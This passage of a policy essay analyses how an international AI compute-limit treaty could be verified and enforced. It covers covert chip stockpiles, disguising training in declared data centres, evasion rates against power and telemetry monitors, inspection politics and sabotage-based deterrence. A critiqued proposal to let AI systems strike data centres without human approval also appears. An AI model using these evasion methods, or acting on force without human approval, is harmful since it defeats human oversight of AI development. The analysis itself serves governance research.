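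The scenario's estimate of what China could divert is higher. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving unambiguous evidence of cheating, if it prepared competently for a year before the deal and the United States enforced its side competently. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds them.

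These percentages look small partly because they are shares of the world's chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If China's share were the same in 2029, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be about 8% of its own stock. *Introducing Plan A* says inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and then applies the same figure to the chips in China, but inspectors could account for 98.5% of the world's chips and still miss much more than 1.5% of China's.

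A project with half a per cent of the world's research compute would not win an open race. *Plan A* estimates that when AI systems are improving their successors, cutting their compute to a tenth would make progress about six times slower (with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8). If another tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower.

A hidden stock of 500,000 H100s would be more dangerous under a halt like MIRI's than under *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* lets legal projects keep adding compute, which makes it hard for a covert one to catch up. Under a halt, the covert project would be the only one advancing, and it would need only to pass the point where the others stopped. Running at half speed, its chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over an hour. They would amount to about three quarters of what xAI had at the end of 2025. But they would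 wear out, and the cheating government could not easily replace them if inspectors controlled all new production.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a covert project using 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Whether it would stay undetected that long depends on the yearly chance of detection, and so on the abilities of intelligence agencies, which are hard to judge from public information. If the chance of detection were 5% a year, the project would have a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 20% a year, it would have an 11% chance.

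A project that slow is easier to deter than a fast one. In the earlier example, where the gain from success was five times the loss from discovery, deterring a three-year project required a 45% yearly chance of detection. For a ten-year project, about 16% would be enough. Better algorithms could remove much of this advantage by shortening the project without adding chips that inspectors could find.

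## Misuse of declared data centres, and what inspection reveals

A government could also break a compute limit with chips it had declared. Five per cent of China's chips at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult to hide in a secret site. In declared data centres, the government would only need to lie about how the chips were being used.

### Training under another name

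The simplest lie would be to declare a training run as inference or ordinary scientific computing. But training uses chips in a distinctive pattern, which affects their power use, temperature and memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a program that looks for training in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide. It was right 98.2% of the time on nine chip models. They then disguised training in 20 ways, each time testing the program on a disguise it had not seen. It detected at least 90% of the training for 15 of the disguises, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43 and 87%.

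These results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings. A government that ran the data centre would control the software that reports them, and the tamper-proof equipment that could prevent falsification does not exist yet.

Inspectors could attach their own sensors instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current readings, they could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tried four ways of disguising training and detected three of them at least 99% of the time, and the fourth at least 98% of the time once they added another rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

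Both teams taught their programs with examples of training, so the programs might miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by recording the chips' supply current during permitted work as a reference and flagging anything that looked different. The monitor found all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recordings, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need another way to know what the chips were doing during those recordings.

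Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm isn't enough to establish a rate, but if the same rate held at a site with 10,000 chips, the site would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour.

One meter for the whole building would be more practical. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects this cycle. It identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise prevented detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of measurement detected 87% of the runs that used it. The disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to train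 an equally good model. A company might find that too expensive, but a government with plenty of declared chips might not. Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data centre, and they warn that other computing work with a similar power cycle would also set off the detector.

### How much work the chips did

If a treaty allowed small training runs, inspectors would have to measure the size of a run as well as detect it. Power use is a poor guide to size because the energy needed for each operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. The upper bound was 116% of what the chips could do at the declared numerical precision, which is possible because chips work faster at lower precision. They also found a method that hid at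 least 41%.

Further checks, including rerunning the declared work, reduced the worst case to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about two days.

Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips had done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that each data centre keep a register of its work. Inspectors would rerun part of this work in a separate data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the operator would have to show that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden run.

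Inspectors could detect false records in a data centre's register of work by checking a small random sample. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. But sampling the register can't reveal work that the operator left out of it.

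Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a device to deal with that. It would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed through. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, which they could not turn back into the original data. They could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. A government could still train a secret model inside the building, but it could not send the model out through those cables without leaving a record. Guards would have to make sure nobody carried it out on a disk.

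### Split runs and exempt chips

A developer could also divide a large run among several cloud companies, so that each saw only a small run. Ten runs of 10²³ FLOP would together reach the MIRI draft's limit. To catch this, each company would have to recognise training on its own chips and report it to a common register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that programs for recognising training become less accurate when developers spread the training across providers. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that used several chips, but each run they tested used a single machine with at most eight chips.

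A register would help a government catch violations by its own companies. It would be less useful against the government itself, which could order every provider to file a false report. Foreign inspectors could more easily check physical limits on the links between chips. In one example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text answers to users, but it would prevent the chips from contributing efficiently to a larger training run. The equipment would need only minor changes, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

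Governments might accept such rules for commercial data centres and ask for an exemption for military ones. Even a small exemption could defeat a halt. One per cent of China's chips at the end of 2025 would have been about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day at half speed. Both governments would have to agree how many chips could be exempt, and inspectors would at least have to count them, because otherwise either government could move as many chips as it liked to military bases.

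Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for a harder case: a treaty that also covers secret military and intelligence work. They conclude that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that governments probably could after about five years of serious effort.

| Misuse | Check | Could inspectors use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Training declared as other work | Chip readings, current probes, power meters | No; researchers have tested them only on single machines or in simulations |
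| A run larger than declared | Registers of chip use, with some work rerun | No; this needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A run split among sites | A common register and limits on links between chips | Partly; the links need modified equipment |
| Forbidden work on exempt chips | A ceiling on the number of exempt chips | Yes, if the government lets inspectors count them |

### More capability from the same compute

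A government could also make progress without breaking any rule, by using better algorithms. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a model by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, and training it would then be legal under a fixed cap of 10²⁴.

The result depends heavily on the rate. The table shows what would happen to the same model at different rates. It also shows how long sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need to train the model at half speed. At the start, they would need about 40 years.

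| Yearly reduction in compute | Compute needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 18 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 10²² FLOP | 2 weeks |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 2 hours |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a widely used estimate that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a rate of about 2.7 times a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.4). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about six. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least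 compute. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* says a rate of ten or more is possible, but that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift an estimate almost tenfold.

The rate under a treaty might be lower than any of these. Epoch AI suspects that much of the past gain came from better training data rather than better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains depend on the size of the run. A common estimate puts ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000, but for small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be as little as a factor of 20. If the largest gains appear only as runs grow, a cap that stopped runs from growing might also slow progress in algorithms. MIRI's estimate of 60 times is for catching up with a level that other developers have already reached, so it would be weak evidence of how fast anyone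 could pass the leaders if they stopped.

Countries under the same compute cap can also progress at different rates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, partly because of methods that developers keep to themselves. A country with such a method could comply fully and still pull ahead, and a rival that noticed its unexpectedly good models might conclude that it was cheating. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more compute to answer questions, without a new training run.

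Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but the one with the better algorithms would gain by refusing. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, inspectors would need access to far more companies, universities and government offices than at the start.

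### What else inspectors would learn

Giving inspectors more access would make cheating harder, but it could also stop a government from signing. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument in 2020 to explain why states so rarely agree to control arms. Each side wants to see enough to be sure that the other is complying. But inspectors who can see that much may also find weaknesses that their own government could exploit in a later crisis or war. If a state expects the exposure to harm it more than the agreement would help, it will refuse, even if it does not intend to cheat.

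In the repeated game, an 11% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when inspections exposed no secrets. Suppose instead that exposed secrets lower each government's payoff by 1 a year, whether it complies or cheats, for as long as the agreement lasts. Complying is then worth 2 a year instead of 3, and deterring cheating takes a 22% yearly chance of detection. Inspections that exposed these secrets and doubled the chance from 10% to 20% would still not be enough. If the loss were 2 a year, the agreement would be no better than a race.

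According to Vaynman and Volpe, as summarised by Daley, how much inspectors learn depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how deeply it is built into the civilian economy. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no commercial use, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. Biotechnology is at the other extreme. The same tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes may see valuable trade secrets. The Soviet Union used civilian institutes as cover for its biological weapons programme.

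Satellites can find a large AI data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. One cluster may serve a bank, a university and an intelligence agency on the same day. Daley lists what an inspector might learn while checking a single training run, including how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how its best laboratory organises research. Checking only the number of chips in a building would expose much less than checking what they calculate, but inspectors couldn't tell whether the permitted chips were doing permitted work.

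### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley emphasises that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not scientific findings. Inspections also offered opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed about procedures and wording as well, so a compromise on five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive checks.

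A compute agreement could lead to the same argument over alarms from power meters. If a site produced a thousand false alarms an hour, inspectors could not investigate them all, and the two governments would have to negotiate how many to investigate.

Better instruments might not settle the argument. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which politicians chose the standard of proof and then used the scientific uncertainty to defend it. Opponents of a test ban emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, while supporters emphasised how difficult that would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Rahman and Tajdari report a detector that was right 98.2% of the time overall, but whose accuracy fell as low as 43% against the hardest disguises. An American senator who disliked a compute treaty could cite the lower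 figure, and a supporter could cite the higher one.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects a forbidden run from power readings could also reveal how often a laboratory experiments and how reliable its chips are. The inspected country has to consider what its rival might learn from the same data in ten years, with better software. It therefore shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying.

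This could happen, but Daley gives no example of it happening in an AI negotiation, and better monitoring has helped before. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But missiles were an easier case, because inspectors could examine them without entering the offices of the country's leading companies. Whether better monitoring helps or hurts depends on how much it reveals about compliance relative to how much it reveals about everything else.

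Supporters of verification therefore want inspectors to learn the answer to one question and nothing else. The hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose would partly achieve this, since inspectors would never hold the data itself. Both sides could also observe the same light signals in the cables, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. For the next step, running checks on the confidential data, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have verified, possibly in a neutral country. It would release only the results.

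Such a site would be hard to build. Both governments would have to be sure that no one had tampered with its chips, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concludes no single technique can guarantee this against a highly capable adversary. Even sensors that don't read code can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even users' text. Daley calls it conjecture that any system could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the opponent is a state.

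Until such systems exist, inspectors can rely on physical access instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that they could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Baker and colleagues say that states could probably circumvent the technical systems until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend most on visits and interviews, which also reveal more than the other checks.

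### Does secrecy cost an autocracy more?

Inspections would probably reveal more about a closed country than an open one, because outsiders know less about it. In China, inspectors might learn things unrelated to AI limits, such as which data centres support censorship or domestic surveillance. The Communist Party could regard free conversations between foreign inspectors and Chinese engineers as a threat in themselves.

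Suppose that inspections reduce an autocracy's payoff by 1.5 a year in the repeated game and a democracy's by only 0.5. Deterring the democracy from cheating would require a 15% yearly chance of detection, while deterring the autocracy would require 44%. Inspections with a 30% chance of catching a violation would deter only the democracy, even though the treaty gave both the same rights.

But American companies have the most advanced models and the most valuable methods, so Chinese inspectors could learn more of commercial value in California than American inspectors could in Shanghai. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. American companies could also challenge inspections in court, whereas Beijing could order Chinese companies to admit inspectors.

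If China had fewer working chips than its rivals believed, inspections would expose a weakness that the United States could exploit, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. If it had more, it might gain bargaining power by showing them. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, so if China refuses an inspection to hide a shortage, the United States may suspect a violation.

Beijing might object less to checks on equipment than to interviews with its engineers, because slow links between groups of chips, sealed cabinets and a meter on the power cable would reveal less about how China is governed. Washington could test this by offering a treaty with strict hardware limits and few interviews. If Beijing rejected that too, fear of exposing political secrets would be a less convincing explanation for its refusal.

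## What follows when a violation is found

In *After Detection*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) asked what governments would do after finding a breach of arms control, at a time when they were arguing over how to detect one. He reasoned that a violator cares about the consequences because they decide whether it gains in the end, and wrote that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still called what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance.

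In the repeated game, an 11% yearly chance of detection deterred cheating only because every discovery ended the agreement. If the rival ended the agreement after only half of its discoveries, the yearly chance of detection would have to be 22%.

### From an alarm to a decision

The first sign of cheating would probably be ambiguous, such as an odd power reading or a defector's rumour. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a government is cheating, and their monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cheating cases and 10% of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, the 100 cheating governments would set off 80 alarms and the 900 honest ones would set off 90. After an alarm, the chance that a government was cheating would therefore be about 47%.

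Punishment at that point would be slightly more likely to hurt an honest partner than a cheat, but a response could still be worthwhile. If it gains G against a cheat and loses C against an honest government, it is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is above C/(G + C). For a closer inspection, C might be a tenth of G, so a 9% chance of guilt would be enough. For a missile strike, C might be ten times G, which would require a 91% chance. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance of guilt to 88%, and a third to 98%. However, alarms are often not independent, because one unusual but legal computing job could set off every meter in a building.

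The other parties would next ask for an explanation, and the accused government would probably deny the charge. They would learn little from the denial, since an innocent government would deny it too. They would learn more from its response to an inspection request, though less if it is habitually secretive. If a guilty government would refuse inspection 90% of the time and an innocent one only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 47% to 89%. If an innocent but secretive government would refuse half the time, a refusal raises it only to 62%. An autocracy that routinely turns foreigners away can therefore refuse inspection to conceal a real violation and arouse less suspicion than a more open government would.

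Officials would also start with different levels of suspicion. An official who had put the chance of cheating at 2% would raise it to 14% after the first alarm, while one who had put it at 30% would raise it to 77%. Both could reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about punishment. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised on the SALT negotiations and became a critic of arms control, complained that the American debate over Soviet violations was full of "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia".

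In an agreement led by the United States and China, a country accused of a violation might also be one of the two main judges. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that any way of settling disputes that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and that neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. It quotes an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, they bargain and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

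That dispute is about what the rules should forbid, and both sides can see the research in question. A dispute about whether one side had lied would be harder to settle, because Beijing could not agree to stop a project while denying that it existed.

### What each response costs

Iklé's RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), lists four consequences that a violator might fear. World opinion could turn against it, and the injured country could react politically. The injured country could also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. With a compute limit, restoring that situation would mean resuming the AI race.

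The table compares the main responses. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has yet had to enforce a compute limit.

| Response | Cost to the punisher | Effect on the project | Believable against China? | Against a weaker state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Small | Within days, if the accused opens the site | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding chips | Lost sales | Slow, as installed chips keep working | Weakly, with little left to withhold | Yes |
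| Trade sanctions | Higher prices, retaliation | Months or years | In part | Yes |
| Resuming the race | The dangers that led to the agreement | None directly, but the punisher may stay ahead | Yes | Seldom needed |
| Sabotage | Possible retaliation | Hours to weeks | Perhaps, if deniable | Yes |
| Armed attack | Risk of war | Hours | Hardly | Sometimes |

Few responses to a violation by China would be both fast and safe. Inspection could be, but it depends on China's cooperation, and China could gain time by negotiating over access. Sanctions hurt both sides, as the 2025 dispute over rare earths showed, and companies would resist them. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips.

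Resuming the race is a more believable response, because Washington would need nobody's permission and would want to protect itself from a rival it thought was racing. But resuming would also bring back the danger that persuaded both governments to stop. As Gan's example with a 75% risk of catastrophe showed, a government that is frightened enough may prefer to keep waiting even after it has caught its rival cheating.

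Force is a plausible threat mainly against states that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Foreign aircraft have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If the United States held back when China had no bomb, it is hard to believe that it would now attack Chinese data centres on an 88% suspicion of a violation.

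A researcher at MIRI expects leaders to become much bolder if they come to believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They might then threaten to destroy a rival's data centres even if the rival would treat this as grounds for military retaliation. That is possible, but the threat matters most against a government that does not share the belief, and such a government might also doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over superintelligence.

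### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, are wary of treaties without effective enforcement and look to sabotage to provide it. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none should try. They think data centres are so easy to disrupt that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

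A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. If one came too close to superintelligence, hackers could secretly spoil the training run or damage the data centre's equipment. If that failed, the state could attack openly, with missiles as one of the last steps. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Sabotage has an advantage over sanctions because it stops the violator from getting what it wants. A government that expected AI to bring lasting dominance might accept any later penalty, but it would have nothing to gain from a project it expected to fail.

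In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the proposal interesting if its assumptions hold, but notes that it relies on several. The rival has to see the project in time and recognise how dangerous it is. The sabotage has to do lasting damage, and the victim must not start a war in return. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

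Sabotage would also work better against declared data centres than hidden ones, since nobody can hack or bomb a site they haven't found. An agreement would make sabotage easier by giving each government a list of the other's sites. But because the list could be used to choose targets, both governments would have another reason to leave some sites off it.

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, because the victim can pretend that its equipment failed, but secrecy also makes it a weaker deterrent. A threat deters only if the rival knows about it, and a government that explained how it would break into its rival's data centres would help the rival stop it. China can be fairly sure that American missiles work, but it has less reason to be sure that American hackers could ruin a particular training run, and it may believe that its engineers have already fixed the weaknesses.

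### Data centres as hostages

Plan A, the deal that *AI 2040* recommends, would make data centres easier to destroy by putting new American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within the rival's reach. According to Forethought, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If China tried to seize the American data centres, the United States could not defend them, but it could destroy them before leaving. One of the scenario's authors argues that sites farther from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them or might not bother to destroy them.

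Friedman objects that exposed data centres invite a first strike, seizure, or destruction in a false alarm. Nuclear forces keep the peace partly because enough of them would survive an attack to strike back, while these data centres would be valuable hostages that their owners could lose at any moment. Pool's *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961) described a similar worry, common at the time, that "soft" weapons, which are easy to destroy, tempt an enemy to attack first.

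The comparison with missiles is only partly right. Destroying a rival's missiles weakens its ability to retaliate, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. But if China destroyed the American data centres in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy the Chinese ones in Canada. Striking first would help only if the attacker could protect its own data centres, and Forethought thinks it might be able to. A government preparing to break the agreement could secretly disable the remote shutdown, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to hold the sites. It could also copy its models elsewhere before it lost the chips. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose its data centres soon would be tempted to use them for forbidden training while it could.

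The destruction would also affect the two sides unequally. China's economy may depend less on AI chips, but by Forethought's figures the United States would gain a larger lead in compute. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a reserve in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to the compute it had before the deal. The United States holds 80% of the total reserve and China holds 8%. If the exposed data centres were destroyed, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. An American president who wanted to regain the old lead might find that attractive.

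Forethought's greatest doubt is whether the victim of cheating would carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Here the same fear would restrain the side that is supposed to punish. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own in return, so it would have to be sure that the alternative, a very fast race, was worse. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. By that stage of the scenario, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy in both countries.

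Forethought suggests that one possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but it would leave no time to question the evidence. With the alarm in the example above, 53% of such a system's attacks would hit innocent countries. For 99% of its attacks to hit actual violators, it could raise a false alarm in only about one in 1,100 innocent cases. The strategist Thomas Schelling describes the same problem with missiles in an extract on the blog Isegoria, where he writes that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well but poses "an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain.

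The arrangement would also be harder to manage with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably have to be near the United States and others near China. The United States could then stop a European breakout only with China's help, and could not stop China and Europe if they broke out together.

### Secret cheating and open collapse

A government that cheats in secret wants the agreement to survive, because it gains from the other side's restraint. An agreement can also end openly without any cheating, if a new leader withdraws or the two governments fail to agree on which research is dangerous. Plan A would have to last about ten years, spanning at least two American presidential elections.

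One of the scenario's authors considers the collapse of a slowdown a larger danger than a covert project. He relies on a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating in its first ten years. He puts the chance that a covert project would overtake the legal ones, or come close enough to force them to act, at around 20%. He expects the results of a breakdown to be slightly better, by a factor of about 1.3, but a breakdown is two and a half times as likely, which outweighs that difference. These are personal estimates, but they don't depend on either government being unusually dishonest.

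The two dangers also differ in scale. A covert project might have half a per cent of the world's compute, but a government that withdrew openly could use all the chips it controlled. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they could all work on one job at half speed, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes. Under Plan A, the stock of chips would keep growing during the agreement, so a later collapse would be more dangerous.

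Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder. In its reading of the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. That would leave the parties no time for a challenge, a denial and a joint decision. A government could also gain a large advantage at once by adopting all the published algorithms that the agreement had banned.

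Forethought's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software, which would make a collapse less sudden. But software can leak to a covert project much more easily than chips can, and models improved this way may be harder to make safe. Forethought leans towards starting with a freeze, partly because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built.

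Cold War planners faced a similar choice when they set limits on missiles. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* explains that each side was meant to have so many missiles that the other could overwhelm them only through a violation too big to hide. Plan A applies the same reasoning, since a small covert project matters less when the legal projects have a lot of compute. But unlike missiles in silos, which did not help anyone build better missiles faster, AI chips would speed up AI development once the agreement ended.

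### The day after

If the agreement collapsed, each government's options would depend on what the agreement had let it keep. If a halt had preserved the old stocks of chips, the United States would restart with about ten times China's compute, according to the scenario's pre-deal figures. China would therefore have good reason to keep such an agreement alive even after a serious dispute, and the United States might be more tempted to leave.

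Under Plan A, China and America would be more evenly matched after a collapse. If neither government destroyed the other's data centres, China would restart with more than half of America's compute and access to the same published algorithms. Forethought thinks that China's industrial strength might then let it win. If each destroyed the other's, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips, but would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips. In either case, China would be in a stronger position than before it signed, so it would fear a collapse less.

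Neither government would have to start racing at once. Each could keep its largest clusters idle for a few weeks and invite the other's inspectors to confirm it while they negotiated. But each would fear that the other was using the time to train, so such an offer would be hard to trust if it came after the inspectors had left. Friedman recommends agreeing on withdrawal periods in advance. The NPT, for example, requires three months' notice. A notice period for a compute limit would help only if the inspectors stayed and the chips remained under the old restrictions until it ended, because two weeks of unrestricted training might be enough to decide the race.

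## Whether autocracies keep agreements less often than democracies

Secrecy is the main reason to doubt an autocracy's promises, but the form of government also affects how long a leader expects to rule, who could punish him for breaking a promise, and whether his successor will keep it. An autocracy may be the more reliable partner on some of these points.

### What an autocrat can hide, and what he can promise

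Autocracies have no free press, legal opposition or independent courts to expose a secret programme. They often leave no written record of their decisions and frequently mislead outsiders about their intentions, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation. Fear of the police also keeps witnesses quiet, which cut the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 5% in the earlier example of a 500-person project.

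A compute limit would also start from each government's own count of its chips. *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) reviews earlier research, most of which finds that democracies publish more reliable data. Some scholars argue the reverse, because elected governments are more vulnerable to public disapproval and so have more reason to falsify bad news. The review also cites work suggesting that governments can more easily falsify data that citizens can't check. Citizens notice food prices, but they can't count the chips in a military data centre, whether they live in a democracy or an autocracy.

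The best argument that autocracies would keep agreements is that their leaders may expect to rule for a long time, so they have more to lose if an agreement collapses. In the repeated game, an 11% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter a government that would always be in power to benefit from the agreement. The table shows what happens if a leader cares only about his own years in office.

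| Leader | Yearly chance of losing power | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure autocrat | 2% | 13% |
| Elected leader with an even chance at each four-yearly election | 16% | 32% |
| Autocrat who fears a coup | 30% | 59% |

This is unfair to elected leaders, who usually care about their party and country too. It may also be too generous to autocrats. A dictator who loses power can end up in prison or dead, so he might take great risks for a technology that could keep him in charge.

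Investment treaties give the argument some support. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, which uses treaties from 1971 to 2009, finds that autocrats who expect a long rule are willing to sign agreements that protect foreign investors. Those who fear for their position avoid them, because they may need to seize investors' money to stay in power. This evidence is about signing rather than compliance, though, and a government can't seize a foreign factory in secret.

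Autocrats also have more power over companies, although Beijing's orders may be less effective in the provinces. And in an autocracy, no opposition party can win an election by promising to leave the treaty.

### Who can punish a dictator

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. They make the commitment more believable to foreign governments, which know that breaking it would hurt the leader. Political scientists long assumed that elected leaders faced higher audience costs than dictators. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that most dictators face them too. In her account, a dictator faces audience costs only when the powerful people around him can act together against him, they disapprove of his backing down, and foreign governments can see that he is at risk.

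Whether senior officials can unite to remove a leader depends mostly on who controls the secret police and senior appointments. Nikita Khrushchev did not fully control either. In 1964 his colleagues secured the KGB's support and then removed him, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. But Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo. A North Korean official who wanted to replace him could hardly risk asking whether a colleague agreed.

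Weeks tested her argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999, reasoning that a state should be less likely to respond with military action if it believes the threat against it. She estimated how often each type of government met resistance, controlling for the two sides' relative power, their alliances and whether they were neighbours.

| Government making the threat | Chance that the other side responds militarily |
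|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

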